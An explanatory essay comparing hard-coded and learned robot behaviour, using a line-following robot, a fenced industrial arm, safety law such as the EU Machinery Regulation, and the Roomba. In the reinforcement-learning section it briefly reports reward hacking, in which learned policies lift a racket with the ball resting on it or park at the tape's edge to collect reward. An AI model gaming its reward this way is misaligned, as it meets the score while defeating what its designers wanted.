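# When to hard-code a robot's behaviour and when to learn it, and what each asks of people

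## Robot, person and surroundings: the loops between them and two ways to produce a behaviour

A robot's behaviour is what it does in response to what its sensors register. Engineers produce it in two main ways. They can hard-code it as a script of rules, formulas and numbers that another person can read, or they can have an algorithm learn it by fitting numerical parameters to data, to a score or to people's judgements. *Action Representations in Robotics* (2018), a taxonomy of the field, distinguishes the two by knowledge, since a hard-coded robot starts with a set of rules and facts and generally acquires no more.

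It is hard to tell from the outside whether a robot's behaviour was hard-coded or learned. Around 2018, many people assumed that Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid that could run over rough ground and do a backflip, had learned to move by trial and error. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (Fabisch, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the company's few publications up to then contained no account of machine learning for control. The difference matters to whoever has to notice and correct a robot's mistakes, because a script and a set of fitted parameters need quite different repairs.

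### A robot that follows a line

One example is a small two-wheeled robot that follows a strip of black tape across a white floor. Schools build such robots, and some warehouses use larger ones to pull carts. A light sensor under the robot's front reads 0 over the tape and 100 over the bare floor. The robot follows the tape's right-hand edge, where the sensor is half over the tape and reads about 50. The example involves the robot, its surroundings (tape, floor, ceiling lamps, stray boxes) and a person who owns the robot and cares whether the cart arrives.

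The *state*, written s, is whatever one needs to know now in order to predict what happens next. Here it is mainly how far the sensor has strayed from the edge and which way the robot points. An *action*, a, is what the robot does in one instant, in this case how fast it turns. The *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that turns what the robot senses into an action. The *dynamics* are how the state changes after an action:

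s′ = f(s, a) + noise

The function f is ordinary geometry and physics. At 20 centimetres a second, with 50 decisions a second, the robot advances 4 millimetres per decision; if it points 5 degrees away from the tape, the sensor drifts about a third of a millimetre sideways in that time. The noise is everything else, such as a slipping wheel or a bump in the floor. Dynamics are near-deterministic when the same action in the same state gives almost the same result, with variation that is small against what the task tolerates. A slip of a tenth of a millimetre is nothing to a cart that may stray a centimetre, and it would ruin a machine that places computer chips. (The usual textbook form is more general, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for every possible next state. It also covers surroundings where the outcome is not one expected value plus a small error.)

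The robot has access only to sensor readings, not to the state. It can get a reading of 50 both when it is pointing along the tape and when it is about to drive straight across it. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, treat it as normal in robotics that very different states can produce similar readings.

### Three loops at three speeds

The fastest cycle is the *control loop*, in which the robot repeatedly senses and acts under a fixed policy. The line follower does this 50 times a second, and Kober and colleagues give a range of 500 to 3,000 times a second for most robots. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household thermostat, which switches the furnace on and off according to the measured temperature. It keeps a room comfortable in varying weather even though its rule never changes.

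In the *revision loop*, people watch the robot, judge it and change its policy. One round takes minutes if the owner edits a number, and may take months if a company has to collect data and issue an update. Gilbert and colleagues describe a similar but automated loop, which they call behavioural feedback, in which a learning algorithm re-evaluates the policy by its results and adjusts it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the same group, also uses the term for giving a deployed system new parameters to suit the place it works in.

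An even slower loop is the one in which people and surroundings adapt to the robot. Staff stop leaving boxes on the tape, someone re-lays a corner of it in a wider curve because the robot kept losing it there, and the wheels wear the tape grey. Gilbert and colleagues call this exogenous feedback, and suggest that smart thermostats may in time change what a household finds comfortable and the electrical load on a whole town.

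The speeds of the loops matter for diagnosis. Suppose the robot leaves the line at a bend. If a wheel slipped once, the control loop will bring the robot back and nobody needs to do anything. If the robot steers too weakly for that bend, the policy needs revising. If the tape has worn away, revising the policy may hide the problem for a week, but replacing the tape is the better repair.

### One policy, written twice

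Here is the whole policy of the line follower as a script. A positive turn is to the left, in degrees per second.

```
error = light - 50
turn  = 0.8 * error
drive(speed=20, turn=turn)
```

When the sensor drifts right, over white floor, the reading rises above 50 and the robot turns left, back to the tape. A reader can work out how tight a bend the robot can follow, and find a fault in the script, without running it. The reading never exceeds 100, so the robot never turns faster than 40 degrees a second, and at this speed it cannot follow a left-hand bend with a radius much under 29 centimetres. The fault is that if the robot crosses the tape completely, the sensor is over white floor on the wrong side, and the script steers the robot further left, away from the tape.

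A small neural network can do the same job. Its two inputs are the current light reading and the previous one. Each of its four hidden units multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squashes the sum into a fixed range. The output is a weighted sum of those four numbers plus another constant. The network has 17 parameters in total, and an algorithm chooses all of them. The finished network may steer as well as the script, or better, because two readings also show the direction of drift.

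Suppose the robot steers so sharply that the cart spills its load, and the owner wants to fix this. In the script she changes 0.8 to 0.5. That takes a minute, and she can calculate beforehand that the tightest left-hand bend the robot can follow will grow from 29 to 46 centimetres. The network has no parameter for sharpness, so she has to add examples of gentle driving or a penalty for abrupt turns, then run the training again. Afterwards she has to test everything, including the straight stretches that were fine before, because training may have changed any of the 17 numbers. However, she doesn't have to find the right value herself, as she did with 0.5 in the script.

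Even seventeen numbers can be hard to read. When several neurons jointly produce one behaviour, the response of any single neuron is hard to interpret, as *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022) points out.

### Where learned parameters come from

In *reinforcement learning* (RL) a person writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores what the robot does, and the algorithm finds by trial and error a policy that collects more reward. For the line follower the reward in each cycle might be minus the distance of the reading from 50, minus a small penalty for sharp turns. The algorithm usually maximises an expected sum over time,

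J = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where E is the average over many runs, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kober and colleagues gave an early and much-repeated statement of what the method is for: "hard-to-engineer behaviors", where an engineer can score the result but cannot easily spell out the motion. They were also frank about the catch. A reward is often far simpler to state than the behaviour, and yet surprisingly hard to get right. In one of their examples a robot arm should keep a ball bouncing on a racket, and part of the reward is how close the ball comes to a target height. Many of the solutions open to the algorithm simply lift the racket with the ball resting on it. The line follower has the same weakness. If its network also set the speed, the reward above would be highest for a robot that parked on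 the edge of the tape.

Trials take time and hardware. Fabisch and colleagues report that one arm took about 400 attempts to learn to hit a ball off a stand, and another took 75 to learn to catch a ball on a string in a cup. Both arms started from demonstrations.

*Imitation learning* uses no reward. A person drives the robot round the track by remote control, and an algorithm fits a policy to the recorded pairs of readings and turns. It is the easiest method for someone who cannot program. But errors compound, because a small mistake takes the robot somewhere the teacher never went, where the policy is less reliable. The teacher generally has to come back and add examples from those places.

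*Training in simulation* runs the trials in a physics simulator, which is fast and breaks nothing. Engineers often vary friction, weight and delays at random during training so that the policy does not depend on one guess about the real values. Kober and colleagues warned that small errors in the model accumulate until the simulated robot and the real one behave differently, especially in unstable tasks such as balancing a pole. Policies for tasks that stabilise themselves transfer better to the real robot. The bouncing task was harder in simulation than in reality, because the elastic string on the real ball kept pulling it back to the racket.

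Two newer approaches use large models. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly to robot motions. With *code as policy*, a language model writes a readable program that controls the robot.

*Human feedback* can enter any of these. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) classifies feedback by what it conveys and when people give it. Feedback is instructive if it conveys what to do and evaluative if it conveys only how well the robot did. People give it either while the robot acts, or before or after. The owner of the line follower could give feedback in any of the following ways.

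| | While the robot drives | Before or after the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructive** | Push it back to the edge by hand | Steer it round the track as a demonstration |
| **Evaluative** | Press a "bad" button when it swerves | Watch two recordings and pick the better one |

They also separate feedback that a person gives directly from what the robot picks up by observing people. Finer schemes exist. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses nine dimensions, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives six kinds of feedback a common mathematical form. A correction, for instance, is the robot's path plus the change a person made to it. The two-way table is enough to show what each kind of feedback requires of people. To give an instruction, a person must be able to do the task or at least know how to fix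 what went wrong. To pick the better of two recordings, they only need to be able to judge the result, and an algorithm can turn many such choices into a reward.

Most of these algorithms treat people as unbiased judges who make random mistakes. Lindner and El-Assady think this is plainly wrong. People get tired, and their standards change as they learn what the robot can do, so someone who rates a swerve as "bad" at first may not object to the same swerve later in the week.

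### What it means to understand a policy

A policy is *interpretable* if a person can read it and say what the robot will do in a given state, and why. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2025) distinguishes this property of the policy itself from explainability, which is the use of techniques that produce an account of a model after training. Such accounts approximate the model and may misrepresent it. Decision trees and linear formulas, such as the three-line script, are usually ranked as highly interpretable, and neural networks as hardly interpretable at all.

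Readable code, predictable behaviour and a known purpose are separate things, though people often confuse them. The script is easy to read, but nobody can tell from it whether the robot will wobble along the straight. That depends on the dynamics, specifically how far the sensor sits in front of the wheels and how quickly the motors respond. After a thousand laps of one track, the owner may predict the network's behaviour very well without being able to read its weights, though she should not extend that confidence to a new track. The purpose of a setting can also be unclear in readable code, since nothing in the script records why the number is 0.8. Its author may have found that the robot shook at 1.0, or may have stopped trying other values once it worked. A network trained with RL at least has a reward function, which records what its designers wanted even where the weights are opaque.

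Scripts also get harder to read as they grow, unless someone works to keep them readable. *A Behavioral State Vocabulary in Sony ERS-111 R-CODE* (2026), on programs for an early robot dog, recommends dividing behaviour into small routines, each with clear start and end conditions, so that programmers can test each one alone and still reason about timing.

### The usual advice, as a claim

Engineers usually recommend hard-coding when the dynamics are known and nearly deterministic, the robot is simple, and it has a single behaviour to perform. Each condition has a sensible reason behind it, though some of the reasons are stronger than others.

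If a robot's dynamics are known, an engineer can calculate what an action will do before the robot moves. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), planning or optimal control (the mathematics of computing the best actions from a model) can solve the problem when the model is known and the states are observable, and RL is for cases where the model is missing. Fabisch and colleagues add that learned collision avoidance comes with no safety guarantee, least of all while the robot is still learning. But requiring known dynamics may be too strict. The line-following script contains nothing about friction or motors, and a thermostat has no model of the weather, because a control loop can correct for many effects that its author did not know about. Knowledge of the dynamics also goes out of date, since wear and temperature change them.

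The argument from simplicity is based on the number of situations a behaviour must cover. If we divide each quantity in the state into ten levels, the line follower, with two quantities, has 100 situations. The ball-bouncing arm in Kober and colleagues has 20 quantities and therefore 10²⁰ situations, too many for anyone to write rules for one at a time. Learning also gets harder as the number of situations grows, because it needs data from all of them, and Kober and colleagues present this as a difficulty for RL. So we can't tell from the count alone whether complexity is a bigger problem for hard-coding or for learning.

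In their survey, Fabisch and colleagues argue that having a person design a process step by step makes economic sense when a factory builds the same car thousands of times in precisely the same way, and that learning becomes worthwhile when requirements and surroundings change. A robot with more behaviours also needs more rules for switching between them, since ten behaviours allow ninety switches. Robot soccer is a counterexample from the same survey. It involves walking, kicking, positioning and opponents who interfere, yet hand-written play had been the state of the art for about two decades. Three teams won the RoboCup Standard Platform League between 2009 and 2017, and as far as Fabisch and colleagues could establish, all three had written their play by hand, partly because the robots had too little computing power to plan in real time.

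Published comparisons do not settle whether learning works better than hand-tuned or model-based solutions. Fabisch and colleagues found four studies in which learning outperformed such a solution on a real robot, and almost none with the opposite result. They suspected publication bias, since few researchers write up a learning method that did worse.

People also partly create the conditions the robot works in. An owner who tapes only wide curves and keeps the lighting constant and the floor clear of boxes has made the dynamics simple enough for three lines of code, but none of that work appears in the script.

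## An industrial arm in a fenced cell: the conditions for hard-coding met

Factories prepare a robot's surroundings far more thoroughly than someone who tapes a line on a floor. In a typical cell, a robot arm is bolted to the ground, does one job, and has a fence around it to keep people out. This meets all three conditions for hard-coding: the physics is known and almost repeatable, a handful of joint angles describe the machine, and it has a single behaviour.

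The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's own association, counted 5 million industrial robots operating in factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and over 600,000 installed that year. The count includes any reprogrammable arm with three or more axes, whether its behaviour is hard-coded or learned. Solowjow and Aparicio (2018) of Siemens wrote in *Reinforcement learning shows promise for industrial robotics* that most industrial robots did repetitive work, and that their performance depended on how accurately the controllers followed predefined paths. That description is eight years old, and we can't tell from the federation's count how far it still holds.

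### The program, step by step

Suppose an arm lifts metal blanks one at a time out of a fixture (a holder shaped to the part) and puts them on a conveyor belt. Its program could look like this, with times in seconds and speeds in millimetres per second.

```
1   move_joints(above_pick, time=1.0)
2   move_straight(pick, speed=100)
3   close_gripper()
4   if not part_in_gripper: stop("no part at pick")
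5   move_straight(above_pick, speed=200)
6   move_joints(above_belt, time=1.2)
7   move_straight(belt, speed=100)
8   open_gripper()
9   move_straight(above_belt, speed=200)
10  go to 1
```

The names `above_pick`, `pick`, `above_belt` and `belt` stand for *taught positions*. A technician drove the arm slowly to each place with a teach pendant (a hand-held control box), checked by eye that the fingers were properly placed around the blank, and pressed a key to store the position. She didn't have to measure the cell. But the stored positions are right only for this arm and this fixture, and only until either one shifts.

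A stored position describes where the hand should be, while the motors turn joints. The controller therefore has to compute joint angles from a hand position, which is called *inverse kinematics*. For an arm with two joints moving in a plane, with links of length L₁ and L₂ and a target at (x, y), trigonometry is enough:

cos θ₂ = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2L₁L₂)

θ₁ = atan2(y, x) − atan2(L₂ sin θ₂, L₁ + L₂ cos θ₂)

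Here θ₁ is the angle of the upper arm, θ₂ is the bend at the elbow, and atan2(b, a) is the direction of a point that lies a across and b up. If both links are half a metre long and the target is half a metre across and half a metre up, then cos θ₂ = 0 and the elbow bends by 90 degrees, in either direction. The upper arm lies flat in one position and points straight up in the other. The hand reaches the same place in both, but the elbow may hit the feeder in one of them, so somebody has to choose which to use. If the formula gives a cosine above 1, the target is out of reach, and the controller can report the error before anything moves.

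Line 1 is a *timed joint move*. Every joint starts and stops together and follows a smooth curve between its old and new angle, for instance

θ(t) = θ_start + (θ_end − θ_start)(3p² − 2p³), with p = t/T,

where T is the time allowed. The speed is zero at both ends and highest halfway, at one and a half times the average, so a joint that turns 60 degrees in one second peaks at 90 degrees a second. The hand traces an arc during such a move. That is fine in open space and risky next to a fixture, which is why the program changes to straight moves for the last few centimetres.

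The curve fixes where each joint should be at every instant. Getting it there is the job of a *PID controller* on each joint, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula. If e is the desired angle minus the measured one, the controller sets the motor's torque to

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ + K_d de(t)/dt

The proportional term applies more torque the further the joint is from its target. On its own, it leaves the arm sagging under gravity. If gravity pulls on a joint with 20 newton-metres and K_p is 2,000 newton-metres per radian, the joint comes to rest 0.01 radians too low, where the two torques balance. At a reach of one metre, that puts the hand 10 millimetres off. The integral term adds up the error over time and keeps increasing the torque until the sag is gone. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing and damps the swing that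 the other two would cause. An engineer sets the three constants for each joint, and if she sets them too high, the arm shakes.

Like the line-following script, the formula needs no exact model. A heavier blank makes the arm sag a little more at first, and the integral term then makes up the difference. According to Solowjow and Aparicio, conventional control of this kind solves path-following in free space very efficiently. They found it much weaker where parts touch and rub, because contact and friction are hard to capture in simple physical models, and the resulting controllers tend to be brittle and need tuning by hand. (Their own remedy was to keep a PID controller for position and add a learned correction for contact.)

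Line 4 is the only place where the program checks whether it succeeded. A switch in the gripper registers whether there is anything between the fingers. If there isn't, the arm stops and displays a message that identifies the pick as the step that failed. Without that line, the arm would keep moving to the belt with an empty gripper.

### A near-deterministic cell has to be built

None of these ten lines locates the blank. The arm finds it because the factory has paid for steel equipment that keeps it in a fixed place: a feeder delivers the blanks one at a time and the same way up, pins in the fixture hold each one in position, and the fence stops anybody from leaning on the table. Wevolver's *How to Get a Robot to Do What You Want* (2019) describes a trade-off in which, for a given amount of programming effort, a program for a more complex task can handle less variation in its surroundings.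 A programmer can get a robot to lay a table if every plate has a fixed place, but getting it to lay the table in any kitchen is much harder.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the arm depends on the steel pins that position each blank. Suppose the gripper picks up a blank successfully if it lies within 2 millimetres of the taught position, to the left or right. The errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 0.5 millimetres. The arm then misses only when an error exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about once in 16,000 picks. If the pins wear until the standard deviation is 1 millimetre, the limit is only two standard deviations away, and the arm misses about once in 22 picks. Doubling the spread increases the misses some 700-fold, even though the program is unchanged.

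A camera lets the factory do without the pins. It measures where each blank lies, and the program adds the measured offset to the taught position before line 2. The spread of the blanks then no longer matters as long as they stay in view and within reach. The remaining error comes from the camera's measurement and the arm itself. If these two errors are independent, with spreads of 0.4 and 0.3 millimetres, they combine to √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 millimetres, the same as with the good fixture.

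| Set-up | Picks that miss | Average time between misses, at ten picks a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Good fixture, spread 0.5 mm | 1 in 16,000 | 26 hours |
| Worn fixture, spread 1 mm | 1 in 22 | 2 minutes |
| No fixture, spread 10 mm | 5 in 6 | 7 seconds |
| No fixture, camera, remaining spread 0.5 mm | 1 in 16,000 | 26 hours |
| The same camera, knocked 1 mm out of line | 1 in 44 | 4 minutes |

The last row shows the extra checking that the camera requires. Somebody has to calibrate the camera against the arm and recheck the calibration whenever a person bumps the bracket. They also have to test it in the light of a winter morning and a summer afternoon, and on oily blanks that reflect the lamps. The program needs a new line that stops the arm if the measured offset is implausibly large, because the camera may have located a shadow instead of the blank. The script is as readable as before,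 but a reader can no longer tell from it where the arm will go, because that now depends on the image software.

The bell curve also underestimates how often rare events happen. If the feeder delivers one blank in a thousand upside down and the gripper can't hold it that way, the cell misses at least once in a thousand picks, however good the pins are. Most of the engineering in a mature cell goes into handling mishaps like this one, which have little to do with the average spread.

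### Finding the faulty line

Suppose the factory changes its supplier of blanks, and the arm begins to stop several times an hour. The operator can notice this without understanding the program, because the arm stands still and its display shows "no part at pick". An engineer from the integrator, the company that built the cell, looks through the log and sees that every stop came from line 4. She measures a few of the new blanks, finds them 1.5 millimetres thinner than the old ones, and lowers `pick` by that amount. Then she runs the cell slowly and at full speed, records the change and signs it off.

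The change stays local because lines 6 to 9 never use `pick`. She can tell from reading them that the arm will still reach the belt exactly as before. The owner of the line follower, which used a trained network, had to test everything again. Whether a change stays local depends on how the programmer wrote the script, though. If another routine calculates its own position from `pick`, lowering `pick` lowers that position too, and in a program of several thousand lines she may not notice.

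Reading also makes up for a weakness in testing. Two hundred picks without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the arm misses less than about once in 67 picks. To demonstrate one miss in 16,000 by counting alone, she would need around 48,000 picks without a miss, or 80 hours of running. It is quicker to measure where fifty blanks come to rest and calculate the miss rate from their spread. The result is still rough, because a measured spread of 0.5 millimetres from fifty blanks cannot rule out a true spread of 0.6, at which the arm would miss about once in 1,200 picks. But she can check and improve the calculation, and she knows which quantity to measure.

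A more general argument for this arrangement is that if only people can alter a system, someone can judge whether each change is a good idea. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay about limiting risks from advanced AI, makes this argument in terms of control theory, where a closed-loop system feeds its results back into its inputs. A paperclip machine that cannot use its results to change itself will not get better at making paperclips until a person improves it, and that person can apply judgement based on what people care about. The essay compares a nuclear response that needs a human decision with a "dead hand" that launches automatically. The arm in the cell is technically closed-loop, because its PID controllers react to measured angles many times a second, but the argument applies to revisions of its behaviour, which the engineer makes.

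The essay lists several objections. The first is that no system is truly open-loop, because nobody can completely isolate a physical machine's inputs from its outputs. Pins wear, for example, and change what the arm does without anyone deciding that they should. Two open-loop systems can also form a closed one. For example, a belt might speed up whenever the arm finishes early, while the arm shortens its moves whenever blanks pile up. The two would then reach a speed that nobody approved, because different people signed off each program. The checkpoint also works only if the person at it pays attention, and an engineer whose production line has stopped is under pressure to sign.

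These objections show that the checkpoint can miss problems, but not that it is useless. They are a reason to add other checks, such as a scheduled measurement of the pins. A commenter on the essay offered a more practical alternative, in which people approve a range of changes in advance instead of each change. Many process plants have used controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and their engineers limit how far, how fast and in which direction the controller may change a setting. The camera in the cell works this way if the program limits the offset it will accept.

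### What the script costs, and the people it leaves out

Someone has to do all this work before the arm moves its first blank. Wevolver's article points out that designing, coding, debugging and testing can take more effort than doing the task by hand, and that the owner recovers that effort only through repetition. When the product changes, some of the work has to be done again. If a new product needs 40 positions and a technician takes five minutes to teach and check each one, the cell stands still for three hours and twenty minutes and loses 2,000 picks. That matters little in a factory that makes one part for years, but a factory that changes products every week loses those hours every week and may need new pins and feeders as well. Solowjow and Aparicio noted that the spectacular demonstrations of robot dexterity were hard to program and maintain, usually came out of a PhD thesis, and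 had not reached manufacturing.

The ten lines also have no variable for a person. If someone stands between the fixture and the belt, line 6 swings the arm through the space they occupy, and the PID controllers respond to the resistance by pushing harder. The fence makes this acceptable, but people sometimes get past fences.

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (1984), in *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, described the death of a 34-year-old die-casting operator in Michigan in July of that year. He had recently completed a week of robotics training, which included warnings about the danger zone. He still went past the safety rail, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The institute recommended barriers with gates that stop the robot when opened, backed up by sensors that stop it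 if a person gets past the barrier another way. These measures change the cell around the program. Correcting the robot's programmed path would not have prevented the death, and a more accurate arm would have been just as dangerous.

### Safety functions, in standards and in law

For this reason, engineers separate the program that does the work from the *safety functions*, whose only job is to reduce a risk. For example, the switch on the gate stops the arm when the gate opens, whichever line the program has reached. The engineer who edits `pick` has no access to the switch's circuit.

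The main international safety standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell. The new edition is more explicit than the 2011 one about how reliable each safety function has to be, brings in the rules for robots that share a space with people, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. Safety functions are commonly required to meet "performance level d", which means that dangerous failures occur on average less than once in a million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. A technician teaching the arm often has to stand inside the fence. While she is there, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while she holds down an enabling switch.

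A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but a correction, recorded in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, changed it. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), there is no transition period.

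Under the Regulation, faults in a machine's hardware or control logic and reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, authorised or not, and a log must show each version of the safety software for five years after its upload.

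The Regulation sets further requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act beyond a defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to its operators, in a form they can understand, what it is going to do and why. The scripted arm's taught positions keep it within its defined task and movement space, and the engineer can make the required corrections by editing the script. A learned policy needs extra engineering to meet these two requirements.

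The Regulation also requires a third party to assess six categories of product, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. These include safety components that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function. So a camera system that detects people and stops the arm may need such an assessment, although an ordinary gate switch doesn't.

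How far this reaches is unclear, because the Regulation never defines "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that continue to learn after delivery, or also the far more common ones whose parameters are fixed after training. Gowling WLG takes the broad view that any machine learning in a safety function needs certification by an approved outside body. The Regulation's wording fits both readings. It mentions a machine's "learning phase", which suggests learning on site, but it does not expressly exempt a network that its maker trained beforehand. The narrow reading would leave out most of today's learned safety components, so a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on it.

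The law changed again on 27 July, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It removes machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of the same component. The Omnibus also clarifies that a system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify, which would normally exclude learned software that only locates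 blanks inside a locked cell.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties for two years. It is partly right about content, because the Machinery Regulation has rules on self-evolving systems but nothing as detailed as the AI Act on matters such as the quality of training data. Its complaint about timing is weaker, because the same Omnibus also postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its new rules no later than other products. The confederation also worries that the Commission will weaken the requirements when it transfers them, but nobody can judge that until the Commission publishes the text.

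## The robot vacuum cleaner: simple rules in homes nobody modelled

A home has no pins or fixtures to hold things in place, and the people who live there move the chairs every day. The American company iRobot nevertheless hard-coded the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner that it launched in September 2002. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020), one of the robot's engineers, recounts that he and a colleague, Paul Sandin, proposed it in 1999, and that the company gave them two weeks and $10,000 to build a prototype. The publisher of a later book by Jones puts sales since the launch at nearly 50 million.

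The robot vacuum cleaner met two of the three usual conditions for hard-coding, because it was simple and had one job. It did not meet the third, an environment that can be modelled in advance, because its designers had never seen the rooms it would clean, and the same turn of the wheels moves a robot differently on tiles, on a thick rug and against a chair leg.

### Brooks's layers

The method goes back to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who later co-founded iRobot. Most builders of mobile robots in the 1980s divided the control program into stages, such as sensing, modelling the surroundings, planning and moving, and the robot could not run until every stage existed. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) instead divided the program into layers by behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects. The second makes it wander, the third sends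 it towards distant places that look reachable, and the fourth builds a map and plans routes.

The lowest layer is a complete controller by itself. Brooks debugged it thoroughly, never altered it again, and added the next layer on top. A higher layer can read the signals inside a lower one and replace ("suppress") some of them with its own. If the higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower one's signals go through as usual and the robot still avoids obstacles. Brooks ran the system on a robot that wandered around laboratory areas and machine rooms, and he refused on principle to build it an artificial environment of the kind factories build for their robots. He also assumed that complex behaviour need not come from a complex program and may simply reflect complex surroundings.

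### The Roomba's rules

Jones's version is simpler. It needs at least two behaviours, which he calls Cruise and Escape. Cruise ignores the sensors and always sends the command to drive forward. Escape sends a command only after a collision. If the switch on the left of the front bumper closes, the robot spins right, and if the switch on the right closes, it spins left. When both behaviours send a command at once, a piece of code called an arbiter passes on Escape's, because Escape has the higher priority. The more urgent behaviour therefore controls the robot, whereas in Brooks's design the higher layer overrides the lower one, even if the lower one is doing something as urgent as avoiding a wall.

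Here is a simplified script for an early Roomba, with the most urgent rule first.

```
if   no_floor_ahead:    back up and turn away
elif bumper_pressed:    spin away from that side, by a random angle
elif battery_low:       search for the dock
elif time_for_a_wall:   follow the wall
elif just_started:      drive in a widening spiral
else:                   drive straight ahead
```

VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes* lists the spiral, the wall-following, the crossing of the room and the random turn after a collision, and traces them to Brooks's research. The spiral cleans the open floor around the starting point. In the first model the owner also pressed a button marked S, M or L for the size of the room, according to the review *iRobot Roomba* (2002), which confirmed that the robot did not fall down stairs. The rule for docking, which Mechanical Engineering (2009) includes in its summary,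 came later, because the first generation had no dock and its owners had to fetch the robot and carry it back. (Docking is also the task in an experiment that compared a script with reinforcement learning on the Create 2, a hobby version of the Roomba.)

The robot's shape makes a good deal of code unnecessary. It is round, with the two drive wheels on its diameter, so it can always turn on the spot to get away from an obstacle. Jones later tried a rectangular body for a weeding robot, but it got stuck in corners that a Roomba would have escaped easily, he told IEEE Spectrum in *Roomba Inventor Joe Jones on His New Weed-Killing Robot*.

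In the same interview he says that the earliest Roomba had perhaps half a dozen behaviours and the finished one over 50. Most of the added behaviours handle hazards that occur together. For example, the robot may turn away from a staircase and hit a wall. The bumper rule then turns it back towards the stairs, the rule for drops turns it towards the wall again, and this may continue until the battery is flat. Each rule is right by itself, so reordering them doesn't help, and the programmers have to write another behaviour for the combination. According to Jones, imitations whose developers had evidently stopped after the first six behaviours often got stuck.

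### Time instead of a map

Jones's team had the robot clean without tracking its position, because around 2000 a system for measuring position would have added over $1,000 to its cost. People usually suggest that a robot should clean in neat rows and record where it has been, which requires it to track its position. If it starts a five-metre row with its heading wrong by 3 degrees, it ends the row 26 centimetres to one side, about the width of its brush, and leaves a long wedge of dirty floor.

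It is possible to calculate what this costs in time. Suppose the brush is 25 centimetres wide and the robot drives at 20 centimetres a second, so that it cleans 0.05 square metres a second. A room of 20 square metres would take 400 seconds in perfect rows. Now suppose that the robot bounces about so randomly that at each moment it is equally likely to be anywhere. In a short time dt it cleans a fraction dt/400 of the room, and any given spot escapes with probability 1 − dt/400. Over a longer time t these probabilities multiply to exp(−t/400), so the share of the floor that the robot has cleaned at least once is

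coverage = 1 − exp(−t/400)

The neat robot finishes in 400 seconds, by which time the random one has covered 63% of the floor. The random robot reaches 95% after 20 minutes and 99% after about 31. The uncovered area halves every 4.6 minutes, but the robot may still take a very long time to reach the last crumb.

This is good enough for a carpet, because a missed spot does little harm and the robot runs again tomorrow. If the runs are independent, a spot with a 5% chance of being missed on each run has a 1 in 400 chance of being missed two days in a row. Jones also used extra running time to make up for low power. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would empty the robot's battery in about a minute, so he used a weaker carpet-sweeper brush and let it run for longer and more often. The robot needs more hours to clean the floor without a map or a strong motor, but the extra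 hours matter little to the owner.

The formula is too optimistic for a furnished room. A robot that only bounces struggles to get into cluttered areas, so Jones had it follow a wall or an obstacle some of the time. If a corner full of chair legs gets a quarter of the average number of visits, 47% of it is still dirty after 20 minutes. The next day's run doesn't help much, because the chairs will be in the way again. VentureBeat reports that early Roombas covered some areas more often than others.

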